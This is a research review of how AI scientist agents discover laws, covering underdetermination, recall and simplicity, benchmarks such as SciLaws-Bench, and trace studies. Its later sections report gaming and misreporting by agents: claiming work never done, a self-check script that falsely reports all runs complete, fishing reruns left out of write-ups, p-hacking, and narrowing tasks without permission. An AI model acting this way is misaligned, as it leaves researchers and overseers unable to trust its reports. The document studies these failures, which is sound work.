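Even a system that avoids every artifact may be unable to tell which mechanism is at work. McCormick (2026), in *Position: Prioritize Identifying Structure, Not Complex Models, for Scientific Discovery*, argues that this is normal when researchers analyse large collections of indirect measurements. Nineteenth-century doctors, for example, had good evidence that disease came from bad air, since foul smells and stagnant water predicted outbreaks and cleaning up often improved people's health. But germs spread through the same filth, so they would have produced the same pattern. Comparisons of water supplies and laboratory work on microbes settled the matter, which more records of smells and deaths could not have done.

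McCormick proves that no method of analysis can avoid this problem. If two mechanisms produce exactly the same data but give opposite answers to a question, such as whether removing the smell would prevent the disease, a program answers "yes" with the same probability p whichever mechanism is real. It is wrong with probability p if the true answer is "no" and 1 − p if it is "yes", and one of these probabilities is at least a half.

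"Identifying structure" can help. McCormick uses the term for assumptions about the mechanism and about how the measurements arise, together with data that would look different under different mechanisms. Simplicity is one such assumption, so researchers who rely on it should state which measure of simplicity they are using, which other mechanisms fit equally well, and what observation would refute the chosen mechanism.

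In the second generation of one of Gregor Mendel's experiments, round yellow, round green, wrinkled yellow and wrinkled green peas appear in the ratio 9:3:3:1. Mendel explained such ratios by hereditary factors that pass independently from parents to offspring. But a rule that ignores the parents and gives each pea a 3/4 chance of being round and, independently, a 3/4 chance of being yellow produces the same ratio, since 3/4 × 3/4 = 9/16. This rule is shorter and assumes no hidden factors, so a system that prefers simplicity would probably select it. Crossing a first-generation hybrid with a wrinkled green plant would expose the mistake. Mendel's theory predicts equal numbers of all four kinds from this cross, while the shorter rule still predicts 56 per cent round yellow.

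McCormick trained 60 small neural networks on simulated second-generation peas alone, and another 60 on several kinds of cross, each labelled. All of them then predicted the result of the revealing cross. Among networks that fitted their own data about equally well, the average disagreement was 0.095 in the first group and 0.029 in the second. But the second group had seen that cross in training, so the experiment does not show how much the labels alone contribute. It also measures agreement, so low disagreement does not mean the predictions were correct.

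According to McCormick, language models make the problem worse through "narrative collapse", turning several possible mechanisms into one fluent account. Listing several factors doesn't avoid this unless the answer also makes clear which explanations exclude one another and what evidence would distinguish them. In a long conversation, a model may then keep elaborating its first explanation. This is plausible, and an AI scientist that has to write a paper with a single conclusion seems especially prone to it. But the pea experiment involved no language models, and McCormick leaves open how often current models do this.

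### Artifact, noise and underdetermination

A system can report a wrong law because of noise, because of an artifact, or because the data are compatible with several mechanisms, which philosophers call underdetermination. The remedies differ:

| Source of error | Example with yeast | More data of the same kind | New environment | Intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Random errors in the readings | Reduce it | Is no substitute for repetition | Is no substitute for repetition |
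| Artifact | The instrument label | May leave it in place | Exposes it if people collect the data differently there | Exposes it if it breaks the link between label and outcome |
| Underdetermination | Alcohol or lack of sugar as the reason that growth stops | Leave it in place | Helps if the mechanisms predict different results there | Helps if it changes one possible cause and not the other |

More data from the first laboratory eventually favoured the real cause over the label alone, but only because the real cause predicted slightly better. If both had been right equally often, the label would have kept its advantage no matter how much data the laboratory added. *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026) describes the same problem in language models. When a shortcut and the causal answer fit the observations equally well, training a model to predict text does not push it towards the causal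 answer.

A new environment is useful only if it breaks the misleading pattern. If the second laboratory's technicians had also moved stopped cultures to another instrument, the label would have worked there too, and the agreement between laboratories would have looked like confirmation. Interventions are more dependable because the researcher decides what changes. Assigning instruments at random would reveal the label as an artifact within a few dozen cultures. Richards intervened on a possible cause by adding alcohol at the start. But researchers have to suspect a particular artifact or mechanism before they can design an intervention to test it, and in fields such as astronomy they mostly have to rely on new environments.

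A rule that fails in a new environment may still reflect a real cause rather than an artifact. Alcohol, for example, is a real cause whose effect depends on the medium, but a system that discarded every rule that failed somewhere would reject it because of Klem's results in another medium.

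## Language-model agents tested on finding scientific laws

Language models learn from text that contains most of the famous laws, so a formula that a model recalls can look exactly like one it discovered. If a model receives the hourly yeast readings and replies with the logistic formula, it may have inferred the formula from the readings or recalled it from the word "yeast" alone. A recalled formula can be correct, but it doesn't track the truth. The same model might well give the logistic formula for the culture that Richards kept supplying with fresh medium, whose growth stayed exponential.

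Recall also makes a simplicity preference harder to detect. Famous laws tend to be short, so a model that only recites them seems to prefer simple formulas.

### Rearranged laws and invented terms

In *LLM-SRBench*, Shojaee, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) had a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, propose formulas for the 100 equations from Feynman's lectures. Its error dropped sharply within the first few rounds, which suggests that the model had memorized the equations. The researchers built a benchmark of 239 problems to make memorization less useful.

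In 111 of the problems, they rearranged a Feynman equation to solve for a different variable. Newton's law of gravitation, for example, could become a formula for distance:

r = √(G·m₁·m₂ / F)

The benchmark excludes any rearranged problem that a language model could solve without data. Besides the rearranged problems, it has 128 that combine familiar terms with invented ones. For example, a reaction rate might include the textbook term −kA, where A is a concentration, and an invented term such as kA²/(1 + βA⁴).

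The best performer on the rearranged laws in 2025 was LLM-SR using the model GPT-4o-mini, which found 31.5 per cent of them. The best result in any field on the problems with invented terms was 28.1 per cent, in materials science. Another language model judged whether each formula had the right form, ignoring its constants, and agreed with human judges on 94.6 per cent of a sample. Without data, no model found more than 7.2 per cent of the rearranged laws, partly because the problems that models could solve without data had been removed.

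On the benchmark, rearranged equations were much harder than the originals even when both had the same number of nodes, including equations with 15 nodes or fewer. Recall of familiar equations could explain this difference, but a preference for short formulas can't, because the formulas are equally long. However, rearranging an equation also changes the data, because the old output becomes an input that depends on the other inputs. Running a program not trained on text, such as PySR, on both sets of equations would show how much of the difference comes from the data.

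Scores have risen since then, though newer papers use a different measure. In *L2G-SR*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) discard the worst 5 per cent of test points and count a problem as solved if the formula's predictions for the rest are within 1 per cent of the right values. On this measure, LLM-SR with Llama 3.1 8B solves 34 per cent of the rearranged problems and 7 to 60 per cent of those with invented terms, depending on the field. With the same small model, the new method, L2G-SR, solves 44 per cent of the rearranged problems and 68 to 100 per cent of those with invented terms.

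L2G-SR searches for formulas using two scores, the prediction error and a neural network's estimate of how much a candidate's structure differs from the hidden law's. The second score is useful because a wrong formula can fit well. Near zero, x − x³/6 is almost equal to sin x. On the physics problems, replacing the structural score with prediction error lowered the success rate from 89 to 74 per cent and left the final formulas structurally further from the true ones. But the measure of structure treats x² and x³ as identical, so a perfect structural score doesn't guarantee the right law.

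### Altered laws of physics

NewtonBench, by Tianshi Zheng and colleagues, alters the laws themselves. *Model Discovery Agent* (2026) describes 324 tasks in 12 areas of physics, in which an agent chooses experiments and must report a modified law whose physical units are still consistent. In one modified law, gravity weakens with distance to the power 1.5:

F = G′·m₁·m₂ / r^1.5

*Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (2026) explains that each area has 27 tasks, one for each combination of three levels of equation difficulty, three versions of the law and three levels of complexity for the surrounding system.

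An agent that reports the usual inverse square here has probably recalled it. The two formulas have the same number of nodes, so a preference for short formulas wouldn't produce this error, although a preference for whole-number exponents might. Altering a law still leaves parts of the task familiar. *DiscoverPhysics* (2026) criticises recent interactive benchmarks for leaving out much of the conceptual work of discovery, because they typically change the parameters of well-known laws and tell the agent which variables matter.

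*SciGame* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) gave agents both the original and an altered version of each law. For each version, the agent received no measurements, a fixed set, or the chance to choose its own. The laws came from 20 classic topics and from papers published between April and September 2026, after the models' reported training cutoffs. The strict test required accurate predictions and exactly the right formula.

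With four fixed measurements, GPT-6 Astra found 66.7 per cent of the original classic laws and none of the altered ones. Recall explains its success on the classic laws well, since four measurements are rarely enough to identify a law unless its form is already known. Its failure on the altered laws is harder to interpret because some alterations add functions or interactions between variables. An altered law can therefore be longer as well as less familiar, and four measurements may be too few to reveal it.

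Zhao and colleagues suggest that familiar laws may keep models from accepting altered ones, but another of their results counts against this, at least for the strongest model. When GPT-6 Astra received both candidate formulas for a law from a recent paper, it identified the right one in over 95 per cent of cases after a single measurement, whether the law was original or altered. It evidently had little trouble accepting an altered law that someone else had proposed, but had difficulty proposing one itself.

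GPT-6 Astra's strict success rate on altered laws from recent papers rose from 9.7 to 16.7 per cent when it chose its own experiments instead of receiving fixed measurements. But several weaker models did worse when they chose, and even GPT-6 Astra needed more than eight experiments to benefit. Strong models also tended to fit polynomials instead of proposing a physical mechanism. A polynomial is not the recalled law and is not necessarily short, so these failures may reflect difficulty in finding the right form more than a preference for recalled or short formulas.

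### Real data and planted laws in SciLaws-Bench

*Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents SciLaws-Bench, which has 118 problems from six disciplines and draws on 381 papers. Each problem comes in two settings. In the first, the agent receives real data and tries to find a formula that predicts held-out data better than the best published one. In the second, it starts with no data and queries a simulator whose hidden law is a newly altered version of a published formula.

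Fourteen language models took the test with the same scaffold, which let them run Python code for up to 30 turns. Models with an adjustable level of reasoning used the medium setting. They received three scores:

- *Fit*, on real data. A formula that ties with the best published one scores 50, and perfect predictions score 100. If the measure is an error, the score is 100 − 50 × (its error / the published formula's error), with a minimum of zero.
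- *Validity*, on real data. This is the percentage of requirements from the scientific literature that the formula meets, such as never giving a negative amount or rising when a certain input rises.
- *Structure*, on planted laws. The levels are 0 for an unrelated formula, 25 for the right variables or trend, 50 for the published form, 75 for most of the added terms as well, and 100 for the full hidden law.

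| Model | Fit | Validity | Structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 51.3 | 82.9 | 72.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 50.1 | 81.8 | 58.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 48.9 | 80.8 | 58.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 47.4 | 78.7 | 47.7 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 46.1 | 74.6 | 50.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4 Pro | 44.0 | 81.3 | 49.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 20.6 | 56.0 | 33.5 |

On real data, the best models did about as well as the published formulas on average. GPT-6 scored 14.2 points higher than GPT-5.5 on planted laws, but only about one point higher on fit and on validity. Those two differences are small enough that the choice of problems could explain them.

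An anti-hacking check sets validity to zero if a formula contains a hidden lookup table or uses too many constants. Without it, an agent could store much of the data in its formula, as Boué's formula does in a single number. The check also imposes a preference for simplicity, through a limit rather than a penalty. For example, a formula for one problem about the proton could have at most eight constants. GPT-6 failed the check on 0.8 per cent of problems and Gemini 3.5 Flash on 9.3 per cent.

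### Good fit, doubtful law

Huang and colleagues compared pairs of formulas that different models had submitted for the same problem. In the 9,279 pairs with unequal fit, the better-fitting formula was also the more valid one in only 53.6 per cent, counting ties in validity as half. If fit and validity were unrelated, the figure would be 50 per cent. Among pairs whose fit differed by at least 40 points, the figure was 66.4 per cent. Ties pull these figures towards 50. The validity requirements also come from existing literature, which could penalise a new law. Even so, a small advantage in fit is poor evidence that a formula makes scientific sense.

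Qwen3.7-Max produced the best-fitting formula for how gold nuclei capture neutrons, with a fit score of 73. The formula included a second peak at an energy where the data have none, met only two of five requirements and failed the anti-hacking check.

In the problem about how the proton's electric charge is distributed, the held-out data lie outside the range of the training data. GPT-5.4-mini tried several formulas that all had typical errors of about 0.012 on the training data, but their predictions at the far end of the held-out range ran from 0.09 to 1.02. It submitted a smoothly falling formula that met every validity requirement and scored 44 for fit, while eight of the fourteen models scored zero.

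### Testing recall directly

To measure recall, Huang and colleagues gave each model the names, units and typical ranges of a problem's variables, but no data, and asked for the standard formula. They counted a formula as recalled if at least three of five answers had the published form.

All fourteen models recalled the formula in 11 problems, and no model recalled it in 46. Claude Opus 5.5 recalled the most formulas, 44.1 per cent, and GPT-6 recalled 33.9 per cent. GPT-6 recalled 76.0 per cent of the older *AI Feynman* equations, so the new problems are much less familiar. These rates probably underestimate what the models know, because the prompt asked for the most commonly cited form when there were several, and a model might remember a less common one once it sees the data.

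With real data, models beat the published formula in 36 per cent of attempts on problems where no model had recalled it, compared with 12 per cent where every model had. Recall may discourage models from searching further. The famous formulas may also have become famous because they fit well, which would make them harder to beat.

Recall had a clearer effect on planted laws. Models recovered at least the published form in 92 per cent of attempts when all the models had recalled it, and in 61 per cent when none had. But they recovered the full hidden law in only 12 to 13 per cent of attempts, whether or not they had recalled the published form.

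GPT-6 did much better than the average, recovering the full law in 42 per cent of all problems. Recitation can't explain that result, because GPT-6 also recovered the full law in 39 per cent of the problems whose published form no model had recalled. The exact percentages are less certain because they depend on how the judge, another language model, distinguished between the top two levels. In a sample, the judge and a panel of five experts chose the same level in 66.7 per cent of cases, though they almost never differed by more than one level.

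The Beer–Lambert problem is the clearest example of the limits of recall. Under the published Beer–Lambert law, a solution's absorption of light is proportional to the concentration of the absorbing substance and the distance the light travels through the solution. The benchmark's hidden law added further structure to this relationship. All fourteen models found the published law, but none found the full hidden law.

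### Better laws that agents never submitted

An agent may also find a good formula and then submit a worse one. Huang and colleagues recovered the formulas that agents had tried on 66 of the real-data problems and scored them on the held-out data. The best formula GPT-5.4-mini tried scored 14 points higher for fit, on average, than the one it submitted. The gap was only 3 to 4 points for GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5.

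Some gap is inevitable, because the researchers picked the best formula in hindsight, using data the agent couldn't see. But several weaker models tried formulas about as good as the leading models' and then submitted worse ones, so better judgement would have improved their results even without better ideas.

In a second experiment with more candidates, GPT-5.4-mini solved each problem 20 times, then chose among its own answers in groups of five, without feedback from the benchmark. In 60 per cent of the groups, another formula was at least as good as its choice on both fit and validity, and better on at least one. Random choice would give an expected 54 per cent if the two scores were unrelated and had no ties, and 80 per cent if they always agreed. The model was therefore probably not much better than chance at recognising its best formula.

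A different case of poor selection involves the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air since 1958. The hidden law was an exponential curve added to a constant. GPT-5.5 fitted a formula of that kind, compared it with a quadratic, and submitted the quadratic:

c = 369.4 + 1.880x + 0.01375x²

where x is the number of years since 2000. Both formulas have three adjustable constants, and the exponential has fewer nodes, so a preference for short formulas doesn't explain the choice. An exponential can stay within 1.5 parts per million of this quadratic from 1958 to 2026, and the simulator didn't allow queries outside those years. By 2100 the two would differ by more than 100 parts per million.

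### Recall, simplicity or too little data

An agent that submits the published formula without the added term may be reciting a formula, may prefer a shorter one, or may lack the data to detect the term. SciLaws-Bench doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

Even a program that minimised description length could have good reason to omit the term, because noise can hide part of a law. With 100 measurements, a term like the one added to the power law earlier lengthens the formula's description by about 9.9 nats. The program would include it only if the variation it contributes, beyond what the other terms can imitate, is more than about 0.47 times the noise. The benchmark's noise can be as large as a third of the hidden law's own variation, and at that level the program would omit a term that contributes less than about 16 per cent of the law's variation. Agents could measure at least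 100 different points, up to three times each, but some used far fewer queries than the limit or may have chosen uninformative points.

There is also evidence that agents don't always stop at the short form. In a problem about how crystals bend light of different wavelengths λ, GPT-5.5 first fitted a formula with a constant and one fraction. It then tried an extra term, found that the error fell, and submitted the full hidden law:

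n² = A + B/(λ² − C) + Dλ²

Here n is the refractive index, which measures how strongly the crystal bends light. If GPT-5.5 had a simplicity preference, the data outweighed it.

The benchmark's design affects what can be inferred about simplicity from its scores. The judge chose each hidden law based on simplicity, physical plausibility and agreement with the source problem, so very complicated laws are probably rare. But every hidden law differs in structure from its published form, often by an added term, so an agent that always tried one plausible correction to the textbook formula would have an advantage. The researchers asked agents for a form that is "physically reasonable" and behaves sensibly outside the observed range. They didn't ask for a short formula or vary the request.

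A better experiment would start with enough measurements to make the added term's effect several times larger than the noise. If agents then found the term, lack of data was the main problem. If they still missed it, the experimenters could plant some laws that are longer than the familiar formula and others that are shorter:

| Agent's tendency | True law is longer than the familiar one | True law is shorter than the familiar one |
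|---|---|---|
| Recall | Reports the familiar law and misses a term | Reports the familiar law with an unnecessary term |
| Simplicity preference | Misses a term | Reports the true law |

The true law for Richards's renewed yeast culture is shorter than the logistic formula, but an agent that relied on recall would report a logistic formula anyway, perhaps with a very high ceiling. Giving the variables neutral names such as x and y would also test for recall, but it would remove knowledge that legitimately helps the agent.

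The experimenters could then repeat each task with three prompts, one asking for the shortest adequate formula, one asking for the most accurate, and one mentioning neither brevity nor accuracy. A training version would subtract points from the agent's reward for each node in its formula, and vary the penalty per node between runs. If stronger pressure for brevity made agents drop real terms as well as false ones, this would show that the preference can remove correct parts of a law. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A-SR*, use a related idea, with separate agent roles for proposing, analysing, simplifying and reviewing formulas. But all the versions in their main comparison include the simplifying role, so its own effect is unknown.

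Researchers could run a test with fewer resources by reusing the formulas that language-model agents have already tried on planted laws. They could apply selection rules of different strictness to these formulas, as Rao and colleagues did with sets of reactions. They could also check whether the better formulas that agents passed over were usually longer than the ones they submitted.

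## What the working records of AI scientists show

Suppose two agents receive the first seven yeast readings and both report exponential growth. One fitted an exponential, found it close enough and stopped. The other also fitted a logistic formula, found that both matched the readings about equally well, and chose the shorter one. Only the second agent showed a simplicity preference, but a benchmark that scores final answers would give both the same score. Telling them apart requires reading their traces, and several research groups published studies of such traces in 2026.

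### Steps labelled as hypotheses, tests and evidence

*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) reports on more than 25,000 runs of agents built on three language models, in eight scientific domains. Some tasks follow a known procedure, such as running a molecular simulation. In others, the agent has to work out something hidden, such as a molecule's structure from its spectra or the ions in a solution.

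The researchers then examined the reasoning in a sample of 626 traces. A language model labelled the steps as hypotheses, tests, evidence, judgments, updates or commitments, and linked them, for example from a hypothesis to a test of it. The researchers could then search automatically for patterns such as a hypothesis with no link to any test, which counts as an untested claim.

Agents left evidence unused in 68 per cent of traces. They revised a belief after a refutation in 26 per cent, and ran several independent tests of one hypothesis in 7 per cent. The rates differ by model:

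| Pattern (per cent of traces) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence left unused | 81 | 77 | 35 |
| Hypothesis never tested | 48 | 44 | 72 |
| Contradiction left unresolved | 23 | 24 | 8 |
| Belief revised after refutation | 41 | 21 | 13 |
| Rival hypotheses compared | 17 | 7 | 4 |
| Several independent tests of one hypothesis | 13 | 2 | 6 |
| Commitment before any test | 5 | 10 | 11 |

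In one trace, Claude Sonnet 4.5 proposed an isopropyl ester, simulated its spectrum, and found a signal from six hydrogen atoms where the measured spectrum had three. It wrote "So this isn't isopropyl ester". Two messages later it submitted the isopropyl ester anyway, reasoning that simulations can have errors.

A trace counts towards the 68 per cent if it contains a single unused result, so agents could reach that figure while using most of their evidence. The labelling rules also treat every tool output as evidence, even a message that a file has been saved. If an agent had a 5 per cent chance of leaving each result unused, a trace with 10 results would have a 40 per cent chance of being counted, and one with 30 results a 79 per cent chance. Claude Sonnet 4.5 performed best but had the highest rate of unused evidence, perhaps because it tended to make the most tool calls.

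Many of the other 74 per cent of traces contain no refutation, because an agent whose first hypothesis is right has nothing to revise. Unresolved contradictions, which appear in 8 to 24 per cent of traces depending on the model, are better evidence of a fault than a lack of revision.

The labels are fairly reliable. Three experts checked 25 traces and agreed with the language model's labels on 95.7 per cent of items. But they apparently judged labels already assigned, which makes agreement easier. The labelling model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was also one of the three under study. Newer models have since replaced all three, and each agent had only 20 to 40 model calls per task.

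### The model and the scaffold

Ríos-García and colleagues also analysed statistically what determines whether an agent succeeds. The model's reasoning ability accounted for 41.4 per cent of the explained variation in success, the type and scope of the task for 30.1 per cent, and the scaffold for only 1.5 per cent. They conclude that better scaffolds alone can't fix the faults in the traces.

That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. The study compared only two scaffolds, which differ mainly in how the model writes its tool calls. Neither has a separate planner, a reviewer or an organised memory. All the labelled traces came from one scaffold, so they can't show whether a different one would change how agents handle evidence.

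In another experiment, agents started with steps from an earlier run already in their history. On a machine-learning task, one or two steps from a successful run raised the success rate. When agents had to identify molecules or ions, only a nearly complete successful run helped. A nearly complete failed run lowered the success rate on these tasks to 12 per cent or less.

The early steps may not have helped because they were only requests for spectra that any agent would make, whereas a nearly complete run almost contains the answer. The failed runs are more informative because they suggest that agents rarely abandon a wrong hypothesis once it is in their history. In the ion task, however, the replayed steps also left less of a limited sample for new tests.

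### Newer agents

More recent models still have trouble acting on what they notice. *DISCERN* (Huang, Tapia-Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, on 203 tasks based on real life-sciences data. The researchers planted defects in some datasets and left matching ones clean. Agents earned perfect scores in 60.8 per cent of evaluations that tested data checking, 34.2 per cent of those that tested analysis and 0.6 per cent of those that asked for a hypothesis. They often recognised a problem in the data but left it out of their conclusions. They also lost points for rejecting sound data, so more suspicion alone would not have helped.

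*Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) reports that an ordinary planning agent used 83 per cent of its steps for tests and none for updating its beliefs. The paper proposes a protocol to correct such habits.

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on open research problems. Ten scientists, mostly from US national laboratories, proposed 15 follow-ups to published or recent papers and listed the conditions a good follow-up would have to meet. Nine agents attempted all 15, producing 135 submissions. None met every condition, and 114 failed an integrity check, most commonly because the paper didn't match its code, reported numbers that contradicted the records, or claimed work the agent had never done. GPT-6 Astra did best, passing the integrity check on 11 of its 15 papers.

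The score of zero is partly due to strict grading, since one inadequate log file was enough to fail a submission. GPT-6 Astra met 84 per cent of the individual conditions that concerned the research itself. It also graded the submissions, and its grading might have been biased towards its own.

The researchers read 64 of the traces to find out what had gone wrong. In 58, agents accepted weak checks of their own work. In 34, agents recognised they had missed a requirement but wrote it up as a limitation or settled for a poorer solution instead of trying to fix it. In 21, they narrowed the task without permission, for example by running fewer experiments or choosing an easier comparison.

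One of the weak checks came from Claude Fable 5, which had planned to test four types of function at two settings. Its launch script included them at only one setting. The agent then wrote a program to check that every run had finished, but based it on the launch script instead of the original plan. The program reported 41 of 41 runs complete, although four planned experiments had never started. The agent relied on this result in later reviews.

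More time did not seem to help. The researchers set no time limit and restarted agents up to five times, but an agent's longer runs met no more of the conditions than its shorter ones. Harder problems may take longer, which could hide some benefit from extra time.

### Good ideas dropped after weak tests

An agent can also give up a hypothesis too soon. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers on AI, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. The researchers who wrote those papers graded the agent's two results and rejected both.

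On one question, the agent planned to explore for 42 hours and test three methods. It tested one method, saw some positive results and settled on it after five hours. On the other question, which was how to detect a change in the kind of data a model receives, the agent gave up on six approaches within 14 hours. It then wrote a paper arguing that no detector of the intended kind could exist. The human reviewer called this "a huge leap" from a few failed attempts.

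In both runs, the agent started with its most ambitious hypothesis and retreated to weaker ones after small tests that could easily have missed a real effect. AI reviewers repeatedly criticised the drafts, and the agent added caveats in response. A repeat of one task with GPT-5.6 Sol and a different scaffold had many of the same problems. The study can't establish how common these failures are, because it covered only two research questions and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. It also doesn't establish whether the abandoned approaches would have worked.

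*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI in which an agent abandoned an idea that was known to work. Agents tried to match the gains from SDPO, a recent technique for training a model on its own earlier mistakes. Claude Fable 5.1, which had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, tried to implement the technique but abandoned it after several negative experiments. Errors in the agent's code may have caused those results, but a researcher who trusted its conclusion would have discarded a good method. Similarly, weaker models on SciLaws-Bench often submitted formulas worse than the best ones they had tried.

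### Searching for a favourable result

Two earlier models in the Epoch AI test, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, had no prior exposure to SDPO. After an adjustment for slower training, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 15 per cent of the technique's gain, apparently with existing methods. Claude Fable 5 made no real improvement.

Both models reran nearly identical training runs, which made a high score by chance more likely. If ten runs differ only by chance, the best will, on average, score about 1.5 standard deviations above a typical run. Both models recognised this problem in their traces. Claude Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and GPT-5.6 Sol left them out of its write-up. Both models also overstated the novelty of their methods. GPT-6 Astra later got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, and did not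 mention that either, although its trace included a search for "SDPO" in the code it had been given.

P-hacking is trying several analyses and reporting one because its result looks good. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as strong as the observed one if there is no real effect, and researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is 0.05 or less. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) gave four agents simulated data in which every true effect was zero and asked for "one compelling, defensible finding". An analysis chosen in advance would produce a significant result 5 per cent of the time. Claude Opus 5.5 reported one 54 per cent of the time, GPT-6.1-Sol 88 per cent, and the highest rate was 98 per cent.

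Picking the best of several independent tests would have the same effect. With 15 tests, at least one is significant 54 per cent of the time, and with 41 tests, 88 per cent. The request for a compelling finding encouraged this kind of search, so the rates would probably be lower for an agent that had to test one stated hypothesis.

Gunsilius and colleagues propose a correction that doesn't require knowing how an agent searches. If there is no real effect and someone fixes the analysis in advance, the p-value is below any number x with probability x. If an agent selects the analysis after seeing the data, Bayes' rule gives

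P(p ≤ x | selected) = x · P(selected | p ≤ x) / P(selected) = λx

The selection multiplier λ is how much more often the agent picks an analysis when its result looks good. The researchers estimate it by resetting the agent and rerunning it on many subsamples of the data. If λ is 1, the agent's choice doesn't depend on the result. If λ is 2.4, a reported p-value of 0.03 should be corrected to about 0.07. In simulations, this correction brought the rate of false findings close to 5 per cent, but it requires many reruns and an agent with stable habits.

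On real data, how strongly agents favoured analyses with good results varied by model and task. GPT-6.1-Sol was nearly twice as likely to report its chosen analysis of a minimum-wage dataset when the result looked favourable, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 used the same analysis every time. GPT-6-Luna explicitly tried to limit its own search of data on immigration and support for welfare, yet it chose its analysis 2.42 times as often when the result was significant. So an agent's claim that it avoided p-hacking is weak evidence that it did.

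An agent can also change its conclusion without a clear change in its estimates. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026), researchers told agents to prefer whichever defensible analysis agreed best with a hypothesis. The share of Claude Code's estimates that were clearly negative rose from 18.7 to 26.0 per cent, a change within statistical uncertainty, but its overall verdict on the hypothesis flipped. In one run, it skipped a test that its own plan required.

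### Early commitment and simplicity

An agent that stops at the first adequate hypothesis will often report a short one, because agents tend to generate short hypotheses first. These studies do not establish that agents which commit early prefer simplicity, however. None of them measured the complexity of the hypotheses that agents chose, and much of the evidence suggests other causes.

An agent can show a preference for simplicity only if it considers at least two hypotheses. Agents compared rival hypotheses in only 4 to 17 per cent of the traces that Ríos-García and colleagues labelled. Most of these traces therefore contain no choice that could reveal such a preference, though a model might compare hypotheses without writing the comparison down.

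Agents also lean toward simpler claims on some tasks and away from them on others. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, one agent ended up claiming that a detector couldn't exist, which assumes less about the world than a working mechanism would. In the simulations by Gunsilius and colleagues, agents usually reported effects where "no effect" was both simpler and true. A general preference for simple hypotheses would explain the first result but not the second. The task instructions are a better explanation, since one task required a paper with no option to abstain and the other asked for a compelling finding. The comparison is only suggestive because the studies used different models.

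Several other causes could produce early commitment:

- **Haste.** Claude Opus 4.8 left more than half of its model budget unspent on both of Kirgis's questions. But GPT-5.6 Sol spent its whole budget in just over two days and still ran weak experiments, so haste can't be the only cause.
- **Reward for finishing.** *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) argues that agents with a single goal are likely to discard anomalies instead of using them to rethink the problem. The lenient self-checks in *Into the Unknown* fit this explanation.
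- **Weak knowledge.** Ríos-García and colleagues found that two of their three models effectively lacked the knowledge needed to identify molecules from spectra or plan chemical syntheses. An agent that can think of only one explanation has to commit to it.

Kirgis's coauthors themselves disagree about whether to blame a lack of creativity, poor judgment or a tendency to get locked into a belief.

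Committing early to an analysis can be useful. Claude Sonnet 5.5's fixed choice of analysis protected its p-values from selection, which is also why scientists register their plans before collecting data. Early commitment becomes a fault when a system doesn't revise a conclusion that the evidence contradicts.

### One agent that gave simplicity as its reason

*Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?* (Chauhan, 2026) describes a run that comes closer to a real simplicity preference. The agent had to find how the drag on a moving object depends on its speed. In the familiar law, drag is proportional to speed, but Chauhan had planted a law in which it grows with speed to the power 1.6. The agent's own fit gave a power of about 1.54, but it reported the familiar law, citing simplicity. The familiar law predicted new data well enough to pass.

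In this case the agent chose the shorter of two candidate laws. But the shorter law was also the more familiar one, so recall could have influenced the choice. The same type of agent readily gave up a familiar law of gravity. When Chauhan changed the inverse square to a power of 2.3, the agent found the new power in four of five runs. In one of those four, it rejected the inverse square because the orbit slowly turned, which the familiar law doesn't predict. On drag, it recovered the planted power in only one of five runs, although all five predicted well. The agent may have kept the familiar law where the data gave it little reason to change it. The study is unfinished, with only 22 of 60 planned trials graded.

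The agent's preference for the shorter drag law wasn't necessarily a mistake. Fitting the power instead of fixing it adds one adjustable constant. Under the BIC, with 100 measurements, that constant is worth including only if it reduces the squared error by at least about 4.5 per cent. If the reduction was smaller, the agent's choice was reasonable even though the law was wrong. Chauhan planned this comparison but had not completed it.

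### What a trace study would have to record

King recommends that an AI scientist save, for every important result, the prior probability of each hypothesis, what each one predicted, and how much the conclusion depends on those priors. To detect a simplicity preference, researchers would also need to record:

- every hypothesis the agent considered, including those it dropped, in a form precise enough to test
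- the complexity of each one, using measures chosen before anyone reads the traces
- how well each one fitted the data that the agent had when it made its choice
- how familiar each one was, for example how often the model names it when given no data
- how much time and money remained, and whether the agent was free to report no result

Complexity is hard to measure when hypotheses are stated in words. Either of the two explanations of chimpanzee behaviour discussed earlier can count as simpler, depending on the measure, so a study would have to report several measures and check whether they agree.

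Even a complete trace might not contain the real reason for a choice, as GPT-6-Luna's failed attempt at restraint suggests. Rerunning the agent on altered data avoids this problem because researchers observe what it does instead of relying on its explanation. Gunsilius and colleagues used reruns to measure selection for significance, and reruns could also be used to measure selection for simplicity.

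When two laws differ by one extra constant and there are 100 measurements, the BIC favors the longer law once it fits better by more than about 2.3 nats. Researchers could generate datasets in which the longer law's advantage in fit ranges from 0 to 20 nats, run the agent many times on each, and find the point at which it usually switches to the longer law. An agent that switches at 10 nats has a much stronger simplicity preference than the BIC. If the agent's answer doesn't depend on the advantage, it isn't weighing fit against simplicity. Repeating the test with a larger budget, with permission to report no result, or with both laws named in the prompt would show how much haste, pressure to finish, or lack of knowledge affects the choice.

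## Giving research agents scientific norms and auditing them

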